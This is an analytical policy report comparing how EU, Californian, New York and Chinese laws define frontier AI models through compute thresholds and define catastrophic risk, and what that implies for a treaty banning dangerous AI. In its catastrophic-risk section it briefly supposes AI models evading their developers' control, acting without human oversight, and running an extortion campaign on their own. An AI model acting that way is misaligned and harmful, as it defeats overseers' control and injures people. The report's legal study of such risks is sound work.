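# Domestic legal definitions of frontier AI and catastrophic risk: what they show about defining AI limits in a treaty

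## The argument from domestic law, and how to test it

"Frontier AI" is the common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have adopted laws that define such models and the severe harm they might cause, and Chinese authorities have written related terms into binding rules and voluntary frameworks. Lawmakers wrote these definitions for domestic use, and in the two American states mainly to settle which companies must publish safety documents and report serious incidents. The definitions also bear on whether countries could conclude a treaty that bans the most dangerous kinds of AI. One objection to such a treaty is that it has to name what it bans and nobody can define the terms. This objection looks weak if legislatures have already defined the terms, but how weak depends on what exactly they achieved.

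### A call without definitions

Campaigners for such a treaty speak of red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would prohibit outright. The best-known appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. Its signatories, who include more than 300 prominent figures, urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The appeal does not define any. The organisers' FAQ gives examples, such as a ban on AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, but the organisers endorse no particular line and leave the wording to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

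That omission drew criticism, including from Gizmodo in an article titled *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter habryka argued more forcefully that a red line needs an identifiable threshold and that most of the proposed examples lack one. For self-replication, habryka could see no "Schelling threshold", meaning a point so obvious that parties would settle on it without bargaining.

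Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA and was a lead organiser of the Call, replied that the exact wording is "pretty finicky" and has to be negotiated. His own team had been unsure of the wordings, and he thought some would do net harm. He granted that red lines on AI behaviour have a grey area, but denied that this is fatal. He compared them to the limits for nuclear plants and aircraft, which by his account are something like a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. That figure could have been ten times higher or lower, he argued, and the important thing is to have a limit. He would also keep the technical detail out of the treaty and leave it to an expert body, which would revise it as the science advances. In another comment he conceded that the red lines so far "have been largely vague and are not yet implementable".

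A second campaign drew a related objection. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* reports Dean Ball's objection that any version of the policy detailed enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign". Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball* introduces Ball as a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan. His objection is narrower than a claim that the term has no definition, because a workable text might exist and still lose most of the people who signed the short one.

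A sceptic can argue from these remarks that negotiators face a dilemma. AI capabilities increase gradually, so a negotiator must either use a word for the danger, such as "superintelligence", or choose a number as a proxy for it. If the treaty relies on a word, each government can decide that its own project isn't covered. A number is clearer but arbitrary, and engineers will find ways to get the same result while staying below it. Before a state gives up a powerful technology, it wants to be confident that the same rule binds its rival, and neither option provides that confidence.

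Supporters of red lines have raised these difficulties themselves. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records a closed session in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries tried to work out what to prohibit. They questioned what counts as "material" manipulation. On self-improvement, they noted that developers already use AI systems to train other AI systems, so any cut-off would be technically and politically contentious. They also saw that more efficient algorithms could let developers reach dangerous capabilities while staying below a limit on computing power. Because these experts were sympathetic to red lines, their concerns are better evidence that the problems are serious than the same concerns from a hostile critic would be.

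### The reply that legislatures have already done it

The campaigners answer the charge that they are starting from nothing with a list of precedents. The list includes the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, but the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite it for its tier of banned applications, which is separate from its definition of the most capable models. They do not cite the California and New York statutes. This is a little surprising, since the signatories include Scott Wiener, whom the Call lists as the author of California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament.

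Segerie names the AI Act and its code of practice among the frameworks that an agreement should build on. He also insists that an international agreement is "not your local Californian regulation". The experts in London recommended model laws that each jurisdiction could adapt. The Future Society reports that they considered this more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. They did not offer it as proof that a treaty could be drafted.

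None of these people, then, argues in so many words from the domestic definitions to the feasibility of a treaty. What follows is a reconstruction of the argument they could make:

1. If the key terms were beyond definition, no legislature could have enacted definitions of them.
2. The EU, California and New York have enacted definitions of advanced AI models and of large-scale harm from them.
3. The terms are therefore definable.
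4. Negotiators could borrow or adapt the wording, so a treaty need not fail for want of definitions.

This argument is a strong rebuttal to the claim that nobody can define the terms, but its first and last steps are weak. The first is weak because a vote in a legislature proves only that a majority accepted the wording, which may still be poor. For example, the text of California's SB 53 in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, lists "loss of control" of a model among the incidents that developers must report but does not define it separately (*California SB 53*, 2025). The last is weak because a treaty has different parties and would use the terms to set a ban, whereas California and New York used them to set disclosure duties.

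The sceptic's argument also has a gap, because governments do sign treaties with imprecise terms. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) criticised its vague language about states' obligations and doubted its enforceability. States can also negotiate for a long time without agreeing on a central term. In the UN negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, they went through several readings of a draft text in 2025 with no consensus definition of the weapons, and spent much of the discussion on how to characterise them, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Vague terms therefore do not prevent states from signing a treaty, but they are a much greater problem for a ban, because each party will want to know whether another has broken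 it.

### The laws and the terms they use

The definitions rest on a few technical and legal ideas. Training a model means adjusting its numerical parameters again and again until its outputs fit the training data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of those arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary language model, a rough estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

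6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This would put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 in the two American states. Such thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities could be measured.

SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A chess program meets none of these conditions, however much computing power was used to train it. The statute classes a foundation model as a "frontier model" if its training compute exceeds the threshold, with no further test.

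The EU instead uses a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats something as true unless the affected party proves otherwise. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the EU's threshold has the "high-impact capabilities" that place it in the category of models with systemic risk. The developer may then present evidence that its model, exceptionally, does not belong there. This approach keeps the convenience of a numerical threshold and allows for corrections, but it can lead to disputes between developers and regulators.

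| Instrument | Legal status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law in force, binding in all member states | In force 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | State law in force | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | State law, enacted but not yet effective | Signed December 2025; rewritten March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 |
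| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services | Binding administrative rules | In force 15 August 2023 |
| China, Cybersecurity Law as amended | Statute in force, with a general article on AI | Amendments in force 1 January 2026 |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Official guidance, not binding | September 2025 |
| China, scholars' drafts of a general AI law | Proposals with no official status | 2023 and 2024 |

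The two American entries are not independent evidence. New York's legislature first passed its own version, then repealed it. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of foundation model, frontier model and catastrophic risk almost word for word. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the amendment also replaced New York's compute-based test for a "large" developer with California's test of annual revenue above $500 million. The copying suggests that one jurisdiction can adopt another's definition, but these two states share a language and a federal government.

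### Writing, applying, accepting

People in this dispute tend to conflate three claims: that a definition can be written, that officials can apply it to actual cases, and that rival states would accept it and check one another's compliance.

There is no longer serious doubt that definitions can be written. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even contains sample provisions for an outright ban on building artificial superintelligence. But its drafters state that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, and the campaigners' research agenda *AI Red Lines* lists legal drafting among the projects still to do.

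Applying legal definitions is harder, and the difficulty varies from term to term. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight colleagues found a ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction difficult to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person who asks. An answer that is trivial to a chemist may be decisive for a beginner. SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon is open to the same difficulty, which whoever applies the phrase must still resolve. There has also been little practice under the statute so far, and the state's emergency office, which receives the incident reports, need not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

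The domestic laws offer the least help with getting states to accept a definition. A legislature can impose its definition on companies without their consent, and the attorney general can sue those that disobey, whereas a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. David Manheim, who favours red lines in principle, thinks them worthwhile only "if they have force behind them", and a better definition would not address that concern. The experts in London considered coordination between the United States and China a precondition for any universal limit on escalating capabilities, and hard to secure. The speaker in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, who supports a treaty, acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign from dangerous AI activity when verifying compliance. Wording matters here because a state is unlikely to accept a term it cannot check.

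### Four tests for a definition

Whether a term is "definable" is therefore best understood as a matter of degree. A term is definable in law to the extent that officials and courts can decide which actual cases it covers. The first three tests below come from California's SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. They are the three criteria in section 22757.14(b) that concern the quality of a definition, and the department reproduces the section on its page for public comment. This report adds the fourth test.

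1. Can coverage be known in advance? The Department must consider how far a person can tell "before beginning to train or deploy a foundation model" whether the law will apply.
2. Is coverage simple to determine? The aim is "simpler determinations if possible".
3. Can outsiders check it? The definitions should be "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".
4. Does the wording mean the same to every party?

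The Californian criteria only guide recommendations to the legislature, so a definition that does badly on them remains valid. The comment period closed at the start of June 2026, and the Department's first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. The annual review does not cover "catastrophic risk", so applying the criteria to definitions of harm extends them beyond their statutory purpose. The extension seems fair, because companies and governments have the same interest in knowing their legal position whether the unclear term describes a model or a disaster.

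Even a plain numerical definition can fall short on one of them. SB 53 classifies a developer as "large" by its revenue in the preceding calendar year. That is simple to determine, but a fast-growing company starting a long training run cannot be sure whether it will count as large when it releases the model. Outside checking is also harder under a treaty. In California, a public authority backed by the courts does the checking, whereas under a treaty it may be a foreign rival asking to inspect a project that the host country regards as a matter of national security.

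California did not need the test of common meaning, because its own courts can settle what a disputed word in the statute means. Parties to a treaty often have no such court, and each reads the text through its own law and perhaps in its own language. Russell and his colleagues list universality among the properties of a good red line, but they concede that some of their own candidates lack it, because defamation law and the categories protected by discrimination law differ between jurisdictions. Part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on local law, since it covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. A Californian judge knows where to find those crimes defined, but each party to a treaty would turn to a different penal code. The EU is an intermediate case, because its AI Act is equally binding in 24 languages but a single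 Court of Justice can resolve the differences.

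## Deciding which AI models a law covers

The EU, California and New York all classify AI models by training compute, so anyone can check this part of their definitions with arithmetic. The compute threshold is conclusive in California and New York, but in the EU it creates only a presumption.

### The EU's presumption

The AI Act sorts models in two stages. Article 3(63) first separates general-purpose models from specialised ones. A general-purpose model displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. The article doesn't quantify these criteria, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is a rule of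 thumb, so a model that meets it may still be too specialised, and one that doesn't may still be general-purpose. For example, a speech-to-text model that took 10^24 FLOP to train exceeds the compute threshold but falls outside the category if transcribing speech is all it does well. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative.

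Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission states in its guidelines that this standard doesn't refer to a fixed level, so a developer has to know how capable its competitors' models are at the time to apply it. Article 51(2) makes this easier with a presumption that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the standard.

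Before the main training run, the developer estimates the total compute the model will need. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. In the same notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the architecture and training data. The Commission then decides whether this evidence "manifestly" calls into question the presumption that the model poses systemic risk, taking into account how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view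 a model with safeguards still poses risks that the developer must keep assessing. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

DLA Piper expects rebuttal to be difficult, since a developer may have to show that unexpected abilities have not emerged and will not. The firm also calls the criteria qualitative and discretionary, which is fair. The discretion comes from Article 3(64), which does not specify how far a model can trail the best one and still "match" it.

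Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data set, benchmark results and the number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer can therefore predict from its compute that the EU will presume its model to be in the category, but being below the threshold doesn't guarantee that the model will stay out of it.

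### The American number and its origin

California's threshold is 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific data set. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks and adjusts its parameters according to how well it performs them. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text of the amended RAISE Act, states the threshold in the same words.

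The duties fall on developers, so the definition of a developer matters as much as the definition of a model. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. In New York's act, a "person" is an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. A government that trained a model would therefore apparently fall outside the act however much compute it used, and a treaty between governments could hardly keep that exclusion.

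The compute threshold is older than either statute. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. This threshold was meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislature had already put the figure into SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The figure later reappeared in SB 53 and in both versions of the RAISE Act.

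All these texts use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but that is poor evidence that theTHRESHOLD is right. The shared phrase "integer or floating-point operations" suggests that the drafters copied one another rather than studying the question separately, and the original figure was provisional. The EU chose 10^25, which is ten times lower, so the jurisdictions share a unit of measurement but have not settled on a value.

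Copied thresholds might still help negotiators, because a number that already appears in several laws can become the obvious point to settle on that habryka found missing from red lines. But the laws now use two numbers, 10^25 and 10^26, and there is no strong case that either marks where the danger begins.

New York's legislature first defined a frontier model, in the bill it passed in June 2025, as one that exceeded 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Whether a model meets the second condition depends on the price of computing. A worked example in the Commission's guidelines assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half its capacity. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. This costs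 $112 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour and $84 million if it rents for $1.50, so a modest fall in rental prices could mean that the law no longer covers a model of the same size.

The first version also covered distillation. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) quotes the clause, which applied to supervised techniques that use a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill but objected, in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that it placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amended act has neither the cost test nor the distillation clause. New York adopted California's simpler wording and gave up trying to close a known gap in the compute test.

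### Three worked cases

The Commission's guidelines also use the estimate of six operations per parameter and token. Applied to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024 after training it on 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is almost four times the EU threshold, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to such models, although developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California doesn't classify the same model as a frontier model, and Meta would have had to use about 2.6 times as much compute for it to qualify. These classifications require no interpretation because Meta published both inputs to the formula.

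The second case is a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for any one token, and that the developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. The token count is an assumption. Only the active parameters do arithmetic, so the estimate is

6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

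The model is again above the EU threshold and below the American one. Someone who put the total number of parameters into the formula would get 5.8 × 10^26, which is 25 times too high and above both thresholds. The Commission offers the short formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Developers of other models have to count the operations in each pass through the network. Whether the model is covered also depends on the token count. With 95 billion active parameters, it crosses the EU threshold at about 17.5 trillion tokens and the Californian one at about 175 trillion. An outsider who knew the architecture but not the amount of data could be fairly confident that California's law does not cover the model, but could not tell whether the EU's presumption applies.

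The third case is harder because two companies contribute to the model. A large retailer takes an open model that another company trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and uses a further 2 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune it for customer service. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) discusses the same problem for Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned one of these models, Curl argues, it might technically become a frontier developer even though its business has nothing to do with advancing AI.

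The definition of a developer seems to prevent that result. The retailer "has used" only 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2 per cent of the required amount. It could become a frontier developer only if a court also counted the original company's compute. That reading is possible because the threshold refers to a total that includes "the original training run", but it fits poorly with the words "has used". Under the more natural reading, the model is a frontier model without a frontier developer, because the original company stopped just below the threshold and the retailer added too little to count. Nobody would then owe any duties for the model. Curl also warns that, if compute is not cumulative, companies such as Cursor and Character.AI could build products near the frontier on top of open models and escape the statute.

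He proposes that California count cumulative compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, and concedes that this would also be ambiguous. SB 1047 was more precise. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded a compute threshold set by a state agency. At $2 a chip-hour, the retailer's fine-tuning would cost a little over $2 million, so its model would not have counted even if the base model was covered.

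In the EU, the European Commission's guidelines normally make a company responsible for its modified version of someone else's model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The retailer is clearly below that limit. A third of 9.9 × 10^25 is 3.3 × 10^25, and the retailer used about 6 per cent of that. If the retailer did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the limit for a base model with systemic risk would instead be a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. The retailer would still be below it, though by much less. If it had used 4 × 10^24, its legal position would have depended on whether the original developer had disclosed its compute.

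The one-third rule is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. DLA Piper reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less compute quickly and materially changed what a model could do. Fine-tuning a model for customer service is unlikely to change it this much, but fine-tuning one on virology might.

### What training compute leaves out

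The European Commission concedes in its guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy" for capabilities, but defends it as practical because it combines model size and data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Critics point to several ways the proxy can fail. Lawyers most often discuss distillation, in which a student model is trained on the output of a teacher model. For example, training a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by a much larger teacher, takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the developer must also count the compute used to produce any training data that is not publicly accessible, but may leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher has 400 billion active parameters and needs two operations per parameter for each token it generates, this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP.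 The total of 7.1 × 10^24 is below the EU's threshold and about a fourteenth of California's, however capable the student is.

Curl warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher model and releasing only the student distilled from it, but this overstates the gap when one company trains both models. A company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer as soon as training starts, and in New York a large one will also have to report on the risks from models it uses only internally. The company would not have to publish a transparency report for the student, which is a real loss, but the law would still cover it as a developer. The gap is wider when a second company distils a model it did not train, because that company may never come near the threshold.

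Counting the teacher's compute, as Curl suggests California might have to do, would close the gap in principle, but the second company may not know the figure. It would also be hard to decide which models count as teachers, because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models and almost any new model learns something from older ones. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data from the count because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The EU can instead cover a strong student model through designation, which depends on what the model can do, not how it was made. California and New York have no equivalent power.

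Another weakness is that developers often keep their compute secret. Alibaba has not disclosed the figure for Qwen, as Curl notes, so neither the companies that build on it nor the regulators can be sure whether a given version exceeds 10^26. The EU's duty to notify partly solves this, and the Commission can demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's act requires developers to publish a new frontier model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. The state will publish the names of large developers that have registered, so the public can see which companies accept that the law applies to them, but a company that wrongly believes it is exempt will not appear.

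Another objection is that training compute leaves out the computation a model performs when people use it (inference-time compute). A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. Two companies with the same model could therefore get quite different results from it without any difference in legal status. All three laws count the reinforcement learning through which models usually learn to reason at length, which partly answers the objection, but they don't count the computation used afterwards. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that California require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This disclosure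 would cover one important use of finished models, but the recommendation would not create a new threshold.

Efficiency gains are the most serious problem for a fixed compute threshold, because they require no attempt at evasion. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and about 6 × 10^24 in four, which is below even the EU threshold. The experts who met in London foresaw this. California's legislature acknowledged a similar problem in a finding in SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

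Some critics would stop relying on compute alone. Newsom objected that SB 1047 targeted large models regardless of their risk, as Jackson (2025) recounts in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at his request, agrees with him. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* summarises the report's alternative, which would combine compute with benchmark performance, the number of commercial users and the level of risk. Three months after the report, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses compute as the only numerical test in its definition of a frontier model. The law's revenue test affects which duties a developer has, but does not measure how dangerous its model is. A definition with several factors would track danger more closely, but a developer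 could apply hardly any of them before training, when it does not yet know how the model will perform or how many customers it will have.

### Updating the number

Thresholds based on compute need regular revision, and the three jurisdictions provide for this in different ways. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art", such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission has not yet changed the figure, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The guidelines are easier to change because they don't bind developers, and the Commission altered its figure for general-purpose models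 within three months of opening the consultation. Their non-binding status is also a weakness, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

California's executive branch can only recommend changes to the definition, so changing the 10^26 figure requires a new bill. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition, but the legislature replaced that power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, to the extent that this is consistent with the statute's purposes. It said it might publish the comments it received with the senders' names, but the page where it collected them shows none. As of August 2026, several months before the deadline, the state's register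 of agency reports, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. None of the panel's recommendations that CalMatters lists would change the training threshold.

In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend updates to the legislature every year from 2028. It may also make rules to implement the act, but the act does not expressly let it change the threshold. New York's definition matches California's today, but the two could easily diverge, because New York's statute does not refer to the Californian text and a change to that text will have no effect in New York until New York's legislature acts as well.

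For a ban, whether updates raise or lower the threshold matters more than how quickly they happen. California's annual review has to keep the term "frontier model" aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As companies buy more chips, more of them will train models above the 10^26 threshold. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to this "scope creep". Keeping the law focused on the leading companies would mean raising the threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same abilities with less compute.

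Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations is the first that can do something dangerous, and the state later raises the threshold to 10^27 to keep up with the leading companies. A new model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could be more capable than the first and still fall outside the law. That is tolerable in a law that requires information from the leading companies. A ban would need a threshold that tracks the danger, which neither California's mandate to follow the frontier nor the EU's mandate to reflect the state of the art would guarantee.

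### How the definitions perform on the first three tests

The table applies the tests from California's statute to each definition.

| Definition | Known in advance? | Simple to determine? | Checkable by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Mostly | Fairly simple | By the Commission; rarely by the public |
| EU: high-impact capabilities | No | No | Partly, after release |
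| California and New York: frontier model above 10^26 | Yes, for a model trained from scratch | Yes, except for modified models | Only with published or leaked figures |
| California and New York: large developer, by revenue | Usually | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes accounts |
| First RAISE Act: computing cost above $100 million | Roughly | Depends on the prices used | Only with compute figures |
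| First RAISE Act: distilled models | Only in part | No | Poorly |

The numerical thresholds are also inexact. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 per cent, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission also says that it is not feasible to list everything that counts. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count safety testing or failed experiments whose results it discards. Even specialists can misread these rules. DLA Piper wrote that the figure for a distilled model must include the compute used to create the original model, but the annex to the guidelines lists training the original among the items that developers may leave out. California and New York have no comparable guidance, so their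 definitions are shorter, but the same questions will arise there whenever a model is close to the threshold.

For most models these uncertainties make no difference. Llama 3.1 405B is so far from both thresholds that an error of 30 per cent would not matter, and the same is true of the mixture-of-experts model once its token count is known. A rule that settles most cases and leaves only a narrow band in dispute can be defined fairly well in law. However, a ban would give developers a reason to build models just below the threshold, where the counting rules matter most.

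Compute and capability tests also have opposite strengths. A developer knows early how much compute a model uses, but outsiders rarely see the figure. Capabilities become clear later, but anyone with access can measure them by running benchmarks once the model is on sale. A developer that never released its model could keep both secret, and then only an inspection of its data centres or records would reveal whether it had crossed a threshold.

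## Deciding which harms count as catastrophic

California's SB 53 uses a compute threshold to determine which developers it covers, and a definition of "catastrophic risk" to determine which dangers they must assess. Whether a particular danger qualifies depends at least as much on the definition's other wording as on its two numbers, 50 people and $1 billion, which most summaries lead with.

### The elements of California's definition

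SB 53, in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's building, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to large-scale harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost over $1 billion through damaged or lost property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or one of several crimes, or evades the control of its developer or user.

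A risk has to meet all of these conditions. A fire in a data centre that kills 60 people falls outside the definition if the model did nothing on the list. A model that escapes its user's control also falls outside it if no large harm is foreseeable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* misses this by presenting the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. Under that reading, a model able to evade its user would pose a catastrophic risk even if nobody could be hurt. The paper also gives the casualty figure as "50 or more" instead of more than 50.

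The statute defines property as "tangible or intangible property" and excludes any loss in the value of equity. If a company's shares fall by $5 billion after its model causes a disaster, none of that loss counts. The statute is less clear about lost business. Suppose a model acting alone shuts down a port's computers for two weeks, costing shippers $1.5 billion in missed trade without destroying or stealing anything. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the missed trade is a loss of intangible property.

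Several other terms have no definition, including "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury" and "single incident". "Serious injury" is less clear than it looks because the act uses three different phrases for injury. Some incidents are reportable if they cause "bodily injury", and a risk of "serious physical injury" triggers a 24-hour deadline, but the definition of catastrophic risk refers only to "serious injury". Courts often presume that a legislature that varies its words means different things by them, so "serious injury" might include psychological harm. Suppose a model runs an extortion campaign on its own and 60 victims develop severe depression. The definition covers extortion and there are enough victims, so whether the harm counts as catastrophic depends on whether their depression is a serious injury. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, used "great bodily injury" in part of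 its harm definition, which the state's Penal Code defines as a significant or substantial physical injury, but SB 53 doesn't use that phrase.

"Material" occurs twice, with different meanings. A material risk is one that is likely or grave enough to matter, and a material contribution is one that makes enough difference to the outcome. The statute gives no probability for the risk and no measure of the contribution. One exclusion repeats the word without clarifying it. It removes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", but the main definition already seems to leave out such harm.

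SB 53's whistleblower provisions repeat the definition of catastrophic risk but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model". They can therefore protect an employee who reports a danger from a frontier developer's smaller model, even though the developer has no duty to publish a risk assessment for that model.

### How the numbers changed

The figures changed as the bills moved through the two legislatures. An early version of SB 1047 in 2024 used the term "hazardous capability", described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. That version set the property threshold at $500 million and referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. The final version, which Governor Newsom vetoed, kept both provisions and renamed the concept "critical harm". According to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, it also covered "other grave harms"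 of comparable severity. This catch-all meant the drafters did not need to foresee every kind of disaster, but a developer could not know exactly which harms were covered.

| Text | Status | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Extent of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | May be a series of cyberattacks |
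| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Superseded | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| First RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, since replaced | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No single-incident rule |
| SB 53 as enacted | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| Amended RAISE Act | Effective January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
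| Illinois SB 315 | Effective January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

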